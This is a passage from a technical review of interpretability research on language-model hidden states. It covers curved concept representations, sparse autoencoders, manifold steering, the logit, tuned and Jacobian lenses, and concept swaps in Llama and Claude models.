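Not every shape comes from correlations in the data. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to state the compass direction from one American city to another, using data in which no two cities occurred together more than once, so there were no correlations to copy. The network still arranged the cities as a map, because coordinates make the task easy. The full network was 98% accurate. Its accuracy was 93% with only the directions that encode the coordinates, and 22% with those directions removed. The curve for character counts probably has a similar origin. No word stands for "42 characters into the line", so the model has to compute the count, and Gurnee and colleagues traced how it computes and uses it. By contrast, a circle of months could appear in a model's states simply because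 of how months occur in text, which would explain how Llama 3.1 8B can have such a circle and still add in base 10.

### Sparse autoencoders break curves into pieces

A tool that searches for single directions will describe a curved concept awkwardly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes two clean ways in which an autoencoder could represent a curve. A small, fixed set of features could span the flat subspace that contains the curve and act as its coordinate axes. Alternatively, each short piece of the curve could have its own feature. The penalty on active features favours the second way, because an autoencoder usually needs at least two active features to reach a point on a circle with fixed axes, but only one if a feature already points there.

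The researchers trained five types of autoencoder on states from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. Each feature responded to a limited stretch of a curve, neighbouring features overlapped, and rebuilding a curve took many more features than its subspace has dimensions. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to years ending in a particular digit, while others responded to a particular decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, uses temperature as an example. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" responds at one end of the curve, and a feature for extreme heat responds at the other. Someone who read the labels one by one would see two unrelated concepts.

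Features that each cover part of a curve can be regrouped afterwards, though not reliably. Engels and colleagues had grouped features by the similarity of their directions, but this method failed to separate the curves for colours, weekdays and temperature in a later study. Two features on distant parts of the same curve can point in quite different directions. Statistics on which features are active together worked better, especially when they also counted pairs that are active together unusually rarely. The later study used these statistics to recover known curves and find a new one, for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts.

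Gurnee and colleagues found ten features for the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. Autoencoder-like dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, which suggests that the division is not arbitrary. But overlapping features cannot establish that a curve is continuous. An autoencoder would also learn roughly one feature per weekday if the states formed seven separate clusters. The researchers at Goodfire acknowledge this uncertainty, describing their use of the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope".

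### Geometry that random data also produces

Some reported shapes also appear where there is no concept to represent. In a 2024 paper, Kiho Park and colleagues reported that the members of a category, such as kinds of animal, form the corners of a polytope, a flat-faced solid such as a tetrahedron. They also reported that the direction for a category is perpendicular to the directions for differences within it. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged this evidence in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They found the same polytopes for random sets of words, and the same right angles for random and even opposite concepts.

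Neither result is surprising in a space with thousands of dimensions. Any four points that do not lie in one plane are the corners of a tetrahedron, and in 4,096 dimensions the cosine similarity of two random directions is typically only about 1/64. To try to reveal the natural geometry of concepts, Park's group had also applied a whitening transformation, which rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction. This removes correlations that would keep many vectors from being perpendicular. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) tested whitening for mapping states from one language to another, using 17 models and four pairs of languages, and found that the directions whitening singles out gave no measurable benefit over a control with the same spectrum.

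The objection does not apply to the circles, because their order carries information. If the weekday vectors were unrelated to the calendar, the shortest closed route through all seven would follow calendar order only once in 360 cases. For the 12 months, the chance is about one in 20 million. *Spokes, not a Ring* checked the order for every weekday circle it fitted, and calendar order was the shortest route each time. Ripples are weaker evidence of anything specific, because Gurnee and colleagues produced them in a simulation of 100 points that attract their neighbours and repel all others, with no language involved.

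The clusters that Tiblias and colleagues found look more like Park's polytopes, because both represent categories as equally distant corners. The objection is weaker against their method, which scores a shape on states it did not use for fitting and gave poor scores when the labels were shuffled. In the line-breaking study, the objection applies to the nearly perpendicular directions for remaining space and word length, but not to the rotation of one curve against another. The directions for two unrelated quantities would probably be nearly perpendicular anyway, whereas a random head in the same layer did not reproduce the rotation.

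## Experiments that move a hidden state and measure the output

A model's hidden states for the weekdays can lie in calendar order around a circle without the circle affecting what the model predicts. To test whether it does, researchers overwrite a hidden state while the model is running, let the remaining layers process the new state, and measure how the output distribution changes. This procedure, called steering, usually moves the state along a straight line, for example by adding the difference between the average states for Friday and Monday. Manifold steering moves the state along a fitted curve or surface instead.

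Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one curve to hidden states and another to output distributions, then used steering to test whether moving along one curve corresponds to moving along the other.

### One curve for the states and one for the outputs

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B four sets of simple addition questions: 49 about weekdays, 84 about months, 48 about letters of the alphabet and 909 about people's ages. They recorded the hidden state at the last position after layer 28 of 32 and kept the 64 directions with the most variance. The first curve runs smoothly through the average state for each right answer.

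For the outputs, they reduced each distribution to one probability per possible answer, plus one for all other tokens combined, so a weekday distribution has eight numbers. They averaged these distributions over questions with the same answer and took the square root of each probability. The squares of these roots add up to 1, so each distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two such points, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap, and for small steps it is proportional to the distance given by the Fisher metric. In the earlier three-token example, swapping the probabilities of A and B, 0.73 and 0.27, moves the output by a Hellinger distance of 0.34.

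The second curve runs through the averaged distributions on this sphere. For weekdays it is also a loop in calendar order, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to the right answer. The researchers then correlated distances along the output curve with two kinds of distance between hidden states:

| Task | Distance along the curve of states | Straight-line distance between states |
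|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations would be high even if the states had no meaningful geometry, although Goodfire's summary of the work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, stresses that the geometries of the states and outputs did not have to align. If the average states for the 91 ages were random vectors, all about equally far apart, a path joining them in order of age would grow by about the same length with each year, so ages 20 and 50 would be about 30 steps apart along it. If the output curve also grew by a similar length with each year, distance along the path would correlate almost perfectly with distance along the output curve. Straight-line distance between states would correlate poorly, since it would be nearly the same for every pair.

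The researchers supplied the order of the letters and ages when they fitted the curves, so the correlations of 0.999 are weak evidence. The match in order for weekdays and months is a real finding, because they took that order from the positions of the hidden states.

### Steering around the curve and across it

As a stronger test, the researchers moved the hidden state from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, once along the curve and once along a straight line, for up to 50 pairs of answers in each task. They inserted the state from each step into 16 prompts and averaged the resulting outputs. On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability shifted steadily to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, it jumped between non-neighbouring answers, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer.

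To score a path, they measured how far each output was from the nearest point on the output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

distance(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This value is 0 for identical distributions and 0.12 for the swap of A and B in the three-token example. The path's energy is the sum over all 50 steps. For weekdays, the energy was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line. The corresponding energies were 0.36 and 1.09 for months, 2.42 and 6.95 for letters, and 5.21 and 13.49 for ages. On average, the straight line's energy was 2.8 times the curve's.

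Energy does not measure whether the answers come in order. A path whose output jumped straight from Monday's usual distribution to Thursday's would have an energy of zero. The evidence for order comes from the probabilities at each step, but the experiment's design partly guarantees that order. The curve passes through the average states for Tuesday and Wednesday, so steering along it should produce those answers if steering to an average state works at all. A chain of straight segments through the same averages would also produce them. The experiment therefore tests the order of the averages and the failure of the direct route more than the smoothness of the curve between the averages.

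A small calculation suggests why moving the state in a straight line fails. Suppose the state feeds directly into the output layer and the seven weekday vectors are evenly spaced around a flat circle, with each logit equal to six times the dot product of the state and the day's vector. At Monday's position, Monday gets 83% of the probability and its two neighbours get 9% each. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday are the most likely days at 32% each, because the midpoint lies in their direction from the centre. The output becomes less certain but does not skip the days in between. If each weekday instead has its own perpendicular direction, Monday and Thursday get 44% each at the midpoint, and Tuesday and Wednesday get only 2% each. The jumps in the model's output therefore suggest that the weekday averages spread through more directions than a flat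 circle has, or that the remaining layers separate them further.

A straight path also shortens the state, because the midpoint between two different vectors of equal length is shorter than either. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the effects of direction and length in seven language models. They found that a state's direction carries most of the information about a concept, but its length affects how stable steering is. Some of the problems with straight paths may therefore come from the change in length. Testing a path that turns directly from one average to the other at constant length would help separate the effect of length from that of direction.

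### How much of the difference comes from the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues also replaced more of the state when steering along the straight path than along the curved one. On the curved path, they changed only its components in the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest of each prompt's own state. On the straight path, they replaced all 4,096 numbers with a mixture of two averages. An average lacks whatever is specific to the current prompt, which could make the output less natural regardless of the path's shape.

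Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) compared the two paths in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, using the same four tasks and the same layer, but in the instruction-tuned version of the model. They changed the same 64 directions for both paths, and the curve's advantage almost disappeared. On their scale, the energies of the curved and straight paths were 0.101 and 0.101 for weekdays, 0.115 and 0.112 for months, 0.023 and 0.026 for letters, and 0.208 and 0.188 for ages.

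This is weak counterevidence, because neither path steered the model well enough to show much about which path is better. At the end of the path, the intended answer was the most probable token for only 29% of weekday pairs and 42% of letter pairs. Along the weekday paths, the most probable token was a weekday at only 4 to 5% of the steps. It is unclear why changing 64 directions was enough in the original model but not in the instruction-tuned one.

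Oozeer and colleagues tried a third kind of path. They trained a small network to estimate how much each step in the state space changes the output distribution, then searched for the path with the smallest total change. For weekdays they also computed this change exactly, by differentiating through the last layers, and found almost the same paths. Steering along these paths replaced the whole state and reached the intended answer more reliably. Their energy was 12 times lower than that of either other path for weekdays and 2.4 times lower than the better of the two for months, but 1.5 times higher for letters and 2.8 times higher for ages. So a path derived from outputs is not always more natural than one drawn through the states. The researchers say they do not claim a true smooth manifold exists, only that a low-dimensional approximation can be useful.

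### Searching for states that produce natural outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backward from outputs to hidden states. They took 20 distributions spaced evenly along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for a path of hidden states that would produce them. They started with the straight line between the two average states, then adjusted ten control points on a smooth path until the outputs matched the targets as closely as possible.

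The resulting paths bent towards the curve of states. The researchers measured this with an R² score, where 1 means that every point on the path lies on the curve:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances to the curve) / (sum of squared distances to the path's own mean)

The R² scores were 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.24 for the straight lines. The recovery is only partial, because the typical distance from the curve is still about half the path's own spread at an R² of 0.77 and almost three quarters of it at 0.47.

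The design of the search also favoured the curve. The search could change only 32 of the 64 directions, all ones in which the task's states vary a lot. For three of the four tasks, the researchers added a small penalty to keep the path from drifting towards unusual lengths, where the search could find shortcuts. The score counts deviations only in the directions through which the curve runs, so a path could leave the curve in other directions without lowering the score.

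These restrictions matter because many directions barely affect the output. A search through all 4,096 dimensions could find many different paths with almost the same outputs, so the outputs would give no reason to choose the path near the curve. The result supports the narrower claim that, when the state can vary only in ways typical of the task, a path must bend roughly as the curve does to produce natural outputs. The weekday result supports this most clearly, because the search reached 0.77 without the length penalty.

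### Surfaces learned from a single prompt

A model could learn the order of weekdays and ages from its training text. To test an arrangement that was not in that text, Wurgaft and colleagues used a task that Core Francisco Park and colleagues had introduced in 2025. They assigned unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the positions of a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words, in which each word was a neighbour of the previous one on the grid. The prompt did not describe the grid, but a model that learns which words are neighbours can predict which ones may come next.

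The average states for the 25 words formed a dome-shaped sheet, and the researchers fitted a two-dimensional surface to them. Steering along one axis of this surface moved the predictions smoothly across the grid while their position on the other axis stayed nearly constant. Steering along straight paths again made the predictions jump. The same method worked on a 9 × 9 cylinder, which has one open direction and one that closes on itself. On the cylinder, the model gave more than 80% of its probability to valid neighbours.

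For both shapes, distances along the surface of states had a 0.99 correlation with distances along the surface of outputs, compared with 0.90 and 0.81 for straight-line distances. The researchers supplied each word's grid position when fitting the surfaces, so these correlations have the same weakness as those for ages. Their ability to control the two axes separately is better evidence, and suggests that the model formed a usable map of the grid from the prompt alone, which the statistics of its training text cannot directly explain.

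A second dimension also appeared in the weekday task when the researchers made the sums harder. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to add up to 20 days and grouped the states at layer 70 by the size of the number added. The groups formed a stack of circles, roughly a curved cylinder, and the model's answers were less certain for larger numbers. Steering the state around each of the first three circles moved the output through the weekdays in order, and the outputs were less certain on each successive circle. Position along the cylinder therefore carries information about confidence, separately from the day.

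### Late layers, average states and short lists of answers

All of these interventions took place near the end of the network. The researchers chose a late layer because the model has mostly computed its answer by then. In Llama 3.1 8B, only the last few layers follow the chosen point. A match between states and outputs is less surprising there than it would be halfway through the network, where much of the computation linking them remains.

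The evidence from earlier layers is about different questions. Gurnee and colleagues located the character count by intervening at an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but did not compare a curved path with a straight one. A match near the output also does not show how the model calculated the answer, for example that Llama 3.1 8B adds months in base 10.

Averaging makes the curves look cleaner than the clouds of individual states around them. Steering from one average to another shows that the averages work as substitutes for real states, but not that individual states lie on the curve. *Spokes, not a Ring* also found gaps between weekdays, so most points between the averages may never occur in practice.

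The outputs in these tasks are also unusually simple. Each task has between 7 and 91 possible answers, and the answer is the concept itself, so an order among the states can appear directly in the probabilities. Open-ended text has no fixed list of answers. Wurgaft and colleagues say their method does not yet cover refusal, flattery and persuasion, or effects that develop over many tokens. For these concepts, an experimenter would first have to decide what counts as a position between two outputs.

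Ages were the hardest case, with the highest energy even along the curve and the weakest recovery in the reverse search, possibly because the states for ages also reflect their digits. If 31 and 41 lie close together because both end in 1, the curve has to wind back and forth as age increases. The low correlation of 0.36 for straight-line distance fits this explanation, but the experiment does not test it.

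### Steering an estimate of a distribution

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a task whose outputs vary almost continuously. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, without stating its mean or standard deviation. The model's tokeniser has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its output distribution is in effect an estimate of the distribution the numbers came from. The researchers call this estimate a belief. After about 100 numbers, it closely matches the true distribution.

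As the true mean rose from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the average hidden states traced a smooth, bent curve. When the standard deviation changed and the mean stayed fixed, they traced a second curve roughly perpendicular to the first. Summing positions on the two curves did not reconstruct the surface covering all combinations of mean and standard deviation.

They then tried to change the model's belief about the mean from 300 to 500, using last-layer states. Adding half the difference between the average states for 300 and 700 moved the output's mean towards 500 but made the distribution much wider. Moving along the fitted curve also shifted the mean, but kept the spread much closer to 100. A second method used classifiers trained to recognise each mean from the state. Its straight-line version also widened the output, and its curved version preserved the spread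 only for means between about 300 and 500.

The output layer alone would not cause this widening. Because W is linear, the logits halfway between two final hidden states are the average of the logits at the two ends. The log-probabilities of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ are −(x − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Averaging this expression for means of 300 and 700 gives −(x − 500)²/2σ² plus another constant, which describes a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation. The widening must therefore come from a step before W, or from outputs that are not exactly normal far from their means. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* uses this relation between states and log-probabilities to derive a method for steering towards one concept while changing the rest of the output as little as possible.

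The model can also produce wide distributions without intervention when the evidence in the prompt changes. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's mean adjusted quickly, but its distribution widened and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. The curve is the better route for an experimenter who wants to change only the mean, but the model's own states do not always follow it.

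Sarfati and colleagues also looked at earlier layers. Their classifiers could tell nine different means apart with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. This shows that information about the mean is available throughout the network, but not that steering along a curve would work equally well at every layer. The task is purely numerical, and the researchers leave open whether it extends to ordinary language.

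### Moving states from one model to another

If a model uses the shape of a set of its hidden states, another model trained on similar text might use a similar shape. Picozzi points out that the outputs do not determine the distances between states, so the outputs alone do not guarantee this similarity.

In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested whether one model can use another's states after only a rotation and a change of scale. They gave a model a prompt such as "The capital of Germany is" and replaced its state at "Germany" with a second model's state at "France". A successful transfer changes the answer from Berlin to Paris. The early and middle layers build a state at the subject's name that later layers use to look up the fact. The second model therefore supplies only the representation of France, and the first still has to retrieve the capital.

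For a state z from model A, the replacement in model B is

μ_B + sR(z − μ_A)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average states of the two models, R is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and s is a single number. The researchers computed R and s directly from the models' states for fewer than 5,000 facts that both models know. They then tested facts about subjects that they had not used for fitting. When two models have different widths, R also maps between spaces of different dimensions.

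Across 20 pairs drawn from 12 models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, the median success rate was 41%. Inserting the model's own state for "France" succeeded in 55% of cases, which is a more useful baseline than 100% because the model's other states still carry information about Germany. Random and shuffled rotations never succeeded in more than 2.2% of cases. A small trained neural network, which can bend and stretch the space, did significantly better than the rotation for one pair of models and worse for 11. Fitting each rotation in only the 256 highest-variance directions of each model kept a median of 74% of the accuracy.

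A rotation and a single scale factor preserve angles and relative distances, so this is good evidence that these states form similar shapes in the models and that the similarity matters for recalling facts. It does not establish that the shape is a smooth surface, because 256 is the number of linear dimensions, and a shapeless cloud of points in 256 dimensions could transfer just as well as a curved surface with far fewer dimensions.

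Two other studies found that rotations work more widely. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used a rotation to match states between models that had each learned a single language. It found the corresponding state 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without any mapping. The study tested only the positions of the states, not whether a model could use them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fitted one rotation on words and used it to transfer steering vectors between language and vision models. The transferred vectors steered the models in both directions.

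### Training a model towards a chosen curve

Steering tests a geometry that a model has already learned. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026), in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, instead imposed a geometry during training to see whether it helped a model learn to add. They chose a helix like the one that earlier studies had found for numbers in trained models. It places each number x at

cos(2πx/T) and sin(2πx/T) for T = 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000, together with x/1,000

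The sine for T = 2 is zero for every whole number, which leaves ten coordinates. As x rises, the point traces a curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1. Each pair of coordinates works like a clock hand that returns to its starting point after T steps, so the pair for T = 10 gives the last digit. Adding 3 to any number turns each hand by a fixed angle, which makes addition simple in these coordinates.

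During training, the researchers added a penalty when the states for numbers were not arranged like the helix. They subtracted the average state from each state and made a table of the dot products between the states of every pair of numbers, then made the same table for the points on the helix. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two tables. Rotating or rescaling the states does not change the penalty, so the model can place the helix in any directions of its state space.

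They tested the penalty in a model with 53 million parameters that trained mostly on web text, with addition problems making up 2% of the tokens. On problems that never appeared in training, the penalty raised accuracy, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. Each version trained at its own best learning rate, so a badly chosen learning rate does not explain the gap. The penalty also helped in larger models, up to 1.07 billion parameters. It mainly made learning faster. With four times as much training text, the small model averaged 69% without the penalty and 85% with it.

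To separate the effect of the curve's shape from that of each number's position on it, the researchers ran a control that kept every point of the helix but assigned the points to the wrong numbers. The benefit disappeared, and in a version with more arithmetic the shuffled helix made the model worse. Placing the states on a smooth low-dimensional curve therefore helps only when each number's position suits the calculation.

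A separate circle for each digit helped almost as much as the helix. In a setting with more arithmetic, average accuracy was 85% with the circles and 88% with the helix. The tokeniser gives every number up to 999 its own token, so the model has to learn that 47 means four tens and seven units. Splitting numbers into digit tokens made the penalty mostly unnecessary. Hong and colleagues conclude that the helix helps by supplying place value, which fits the evidence that Llama 3.1 8B adds in base 10.

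The benefit also depends on the task and the timing. When the researchers fine-tuned a partly trained OLMo-2 7B on a mixture of operations, the helix raised accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12 to 21 points but lowered it on multiplication by 11 to 12. The helix suits multiplication poorly because multiplying by 3 does not turn the clock hands by a fixed angle. On addition alone, an even earlier version of this model reached 90% accuracy about five times sooner with the penalty, but in models that already added well, the penalty slightly reduced accuracy. Imposing the helix on a finished model's states as it ran, without any training, did not help, which suggests that the later layers must be trained to use a geometry before it can improve the output.

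## Reading earlier layers, and what they hold beyond the next token

At the last layer, one matrix and the softmax turn a hidden state into probabilities. A middle-layer state must first go through the remaining layers, which transform it nonlinearly, mix in information from earlier positions and pass some of its content to later positions. To call the output a projection of a middle-layer state, we need a rule that turns the state into token scores. Researchers have proposed three main rules, called lenses, which often give different results for the same state.

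### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips the remaining layers and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W directly to an earlier state. The final state is the earlier state plus what the later blocks add, so the logit lens amounts to setting those additions to zero, as *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains. The method assumes that a model forms a rough guess at the next token early on and that each layer revises it.

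In the three-token example, suppose an earlier state is (0.5, 1) and the remaining layers add (1.5, 0), giving the final state (2, 1). The logit lens gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1, so it ranks B first, although the model predicts A. If the later layers add roughly (1.5, 0) to every state, we can correct the lens by adding that vector to the earlier state before computing the scores.

To build a tuned lens, researchers train a matrix and a constant vector for each layer. These correct the layer's hidden state so that, when passed through W, it matches the model's final output distribution. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced the method because the logit lens had failed to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one example from GPT-Neo 2.7B, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before layer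 21, while the logit lens did not. The tuned lens's predictions also had much lower perplexity than the logit lens's. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* then used the same method to extract running predictions from recurrent networks, so such predictions are not unique to transformers.

The tuned lens can hide a model's intermediate steps because it learns in training to predict the answer from early clues. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared the lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using prompts that require an unstated intermediate step, such as identifying Mars before answering "red". On that prompt, the logit lens ranked "Mars" and then "red" first in the upper layers but gave meaningless fragments such as "vah" in the lower ones. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38%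 of the way through the network onwards and never ranked "Mars" first.

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from adding a constant vector, which is the same for every input. Its matrix there is close to the identity, so it barely changes the state, and when the researchers removed the vector, the tuned lens's output became almost the same as the logit lens's. A good match to the output distribution is therefore poor evidence that an early state already contains the prediction.

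### How the Jacobian lens works

The same researchers proposed a third method, the Jacobian lens, which measures how changes to an earlier state affect later computation, whereas the tuned lens relies only on a statistical match. Anthropic summarised the method for a general audience in *A global workspace in language models* in July 2026.

The calculation starts with the state h at one layer and one position of a prompt. If we change h slightly, the final-layer vectors change at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives that describes this response, and its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the final vector per unit of change in coordinate j of h. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues computed these tables for 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each and averaged them over prompts, over starting positions, and over the current and later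 positions where the effect appears. The result is one square matrix J per layer. The lens then replaces all the remaining layers with J:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Each token in the vocabulary has a row in the product WJ, which is a direction in that layer's state space. On average over many contexts, moving the state along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to produce "spider" now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix.

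Suppose that in the three-token model, a small change to the first coordinate of an earlier state moves the final state by (0.4, 1) per unit in one prompt and by (−0.4, 1) in another. The average is (0, 1), because the prompt-dependent part cancels. Suppose also that the second coordinate moves the final state by (1, 0) in both prompts. J then swaps the two coordinates. At this layer, A's direction is (0, 1) and B's is (1, 0), so each token's direction is the other's row in W. With these directions, an earlier state of (1, 2) gets logits of 2 for A and 1 for B, whereas the logit lens would rank B first.

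The Jacobian lens applies a derivative, which describes small changes, to the whole state, so it may not predict the output well. In Sonnet 4.5, it matched the model's next-token distribution worse than the logit lens and the tuned lens did through most of the network. It was better than both at finding intermediate steps. Across six kinds of prompt with a known unstated concept, it ranked that concept among its top tokens most reliably, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. Averaging the derivative over as few as ten prompts was enough to outperform both.

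So the map that best approximates the output distribution from a hidden state is not the best guide to the computation. All three lenses agree only in the last few layers, where the state is nearly final. In the first third of the network, the Jacobian lens also gives mostly noise. The researchers do not know whether those layers lack content the model could put into words or hold such content in a form the average misses.

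### How much of a state the token directions capture

A vocabulary has far more tokens than a state has coordinates, so any state can be written as a weighted sum of token directions in many ways. To measure meaningfully how much of a state these directions account for, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues allowed only a few at a time, with positive weights. They added directions until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would, which happened after about 25 in the middle layers. The chosen directions accounted for at most 10% of the states' variance beyond what the same number of random directions did.

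The researchers call the set of all such sums the J-space, though it is neither a flat subspace nor a manifold. In the three-token example with one direction allowed at a time, it consists of three half-lines that meet at the origin, and no neighbourhood of the origin looks like a line. With 25 directions allowed, it is a vast collection of 25-dimensional cones that share edges, which is closer to a stratified space. This shape comes from the definition. Most of the variance in the states lies outside the J-space, so it does not describe the shape of the states.

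The 10% also depends on the choice of vocabulary. A concept such as photosynthesis has no token of its own and appears in the lens only as the fragment "phot". For Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers trained a second model to describe states with short free-form phrases and turned each phrase into a direction. Sums of these directions explained 31% of the variance on average. This figure is not directly comparable to the 10%, because the researchers first rescaled the states to even out the variance between directions.

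### Swapping one concept for another

How much hidden states vary along a direction is a poor guide to how much that direction influences the output, as we saw with the small singular directions of W at the output layer. To measure influence in the middle layers, the researchers swapped pairs of concepts. They calculated how much of each concept's token direction a state contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. After "spider" and "ant" were swapped, it answered 6, although neither word appears in the prompt.

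Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer for the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model first uses the concept and then computes the answer.

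In a further test, the researchers found a vector for each concept without using token directions. They averaged the states from many prompts that imply the same intermediate concept, such as China, and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split the vector into a part made of 25 token directions and a remainder. The first part held only about 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's token directions at their original values, the answer changed in only 6% of prompts, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through those directions in later layers.

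Some of this advantage comes from the method itself, which selects directions by their average effect on output tokens. That would explain why the directions control what the model names when asked, but it does not by itself explain why they also control steps the model never states. The directions work less well for some concepts than for others. In a test with four questions about each concept, swapping countries changed the answer in 42 of 48 cases, while swapping number words at normal strength never did. The model may handle small numbers outside these directions, or its representation of them may not line up with the tokens for number words.

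### Content the model uses without putting it into words

A piece of information in this form can be essential to one task and irrelevant to another. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

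Their other example was the number of characters in a line, which traces a curve through the states of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with fixed line widths, no number words appeared in the Jacobian lens. Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties along the token directions did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, number words appeared, and the same change turned the answer from 46 to 65. The model used the count both times, but only the question led it to represent the count in a form the lens could detect.

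Removing the ten strongest token directions at every position in a band of layers divided 14 tasks in a similar way. The model did almost as well as before on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given text, but much worse on translation, summarising and questions that need an unstated intermediate step. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

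The researchers conclude that models keep a small set of representations ready to be put into words and use them for flexible reasoning, while most processing happens outside that set. They compare this to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a small selection of its contents available to many processes at once. The content outside the set is largely grammatical and bookkeeping information, and they call the tasks that rely on it "automatic". This explanation risks becoming circular, because they also suggest defining "automatic" as independent of the J-space. They say they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

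### Follow-up work and readouts in plain text

There is less evidence from other models. Anthropic published the paper with invited responses, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reports replicating the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda finds the evidence for some kind of working memory persuasive, but doubts that all the finer properties will hold in other models and expects the lens to give many false positives.

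*J-space, open models*, signed by Elie, reports a larger set of experiments on open models. Elie let an AI model run them almost autonomously and disclaims expertise in the field, so the results are best treated as leads. One experiment measured the participation ratio, an effective count of the directions that token vectors use. For 4,096 common tokens, it was only 200 to 600 in the middle layers, because related words have similar directions.

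The lens averages derivatives across positions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute very noisy ones. Their J++ lens sorts the states at each layer into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. The result is still a single matrix per layer, and it finds intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens.

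Lists of single tokens do not show how concepts relate to each other, so other tools translate a state into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a state in text and another to rebuild the state from the description. The training directly rewards accurate rebuilding but not faithful description, though the descriptions became more informative during training. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that such descriptions can include details with no basis in the state. Even so, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect hidden states, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

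### Whether the layers share coordinates

The logit lens works only if a direction means the same thing at every layer, and its failures in early layers suggest that each layer has its own coordinates. There is still reason to expect at least some sharing between layers, because a feedforward neuron always writes along the same vector, and what it writes stays in the residual stream unless a later block cancels it. But the effect of that vector can change, because each later layer reads the stream through different weights.

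Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared each token's direction under the Jacobian lens with its direction under the logit lens in Sonnet 4.5. The two were nearly perpendicular in the first third of the network. Their cosine similarity then rose to about 0.7 just past the halfway point and approached 1 in the last layers. The upper half of the model therefore uses coordinates fairly close to those of the output. The mismatch in the lower layers is harder to interpret because the Jacobian lens gives little but noise there.

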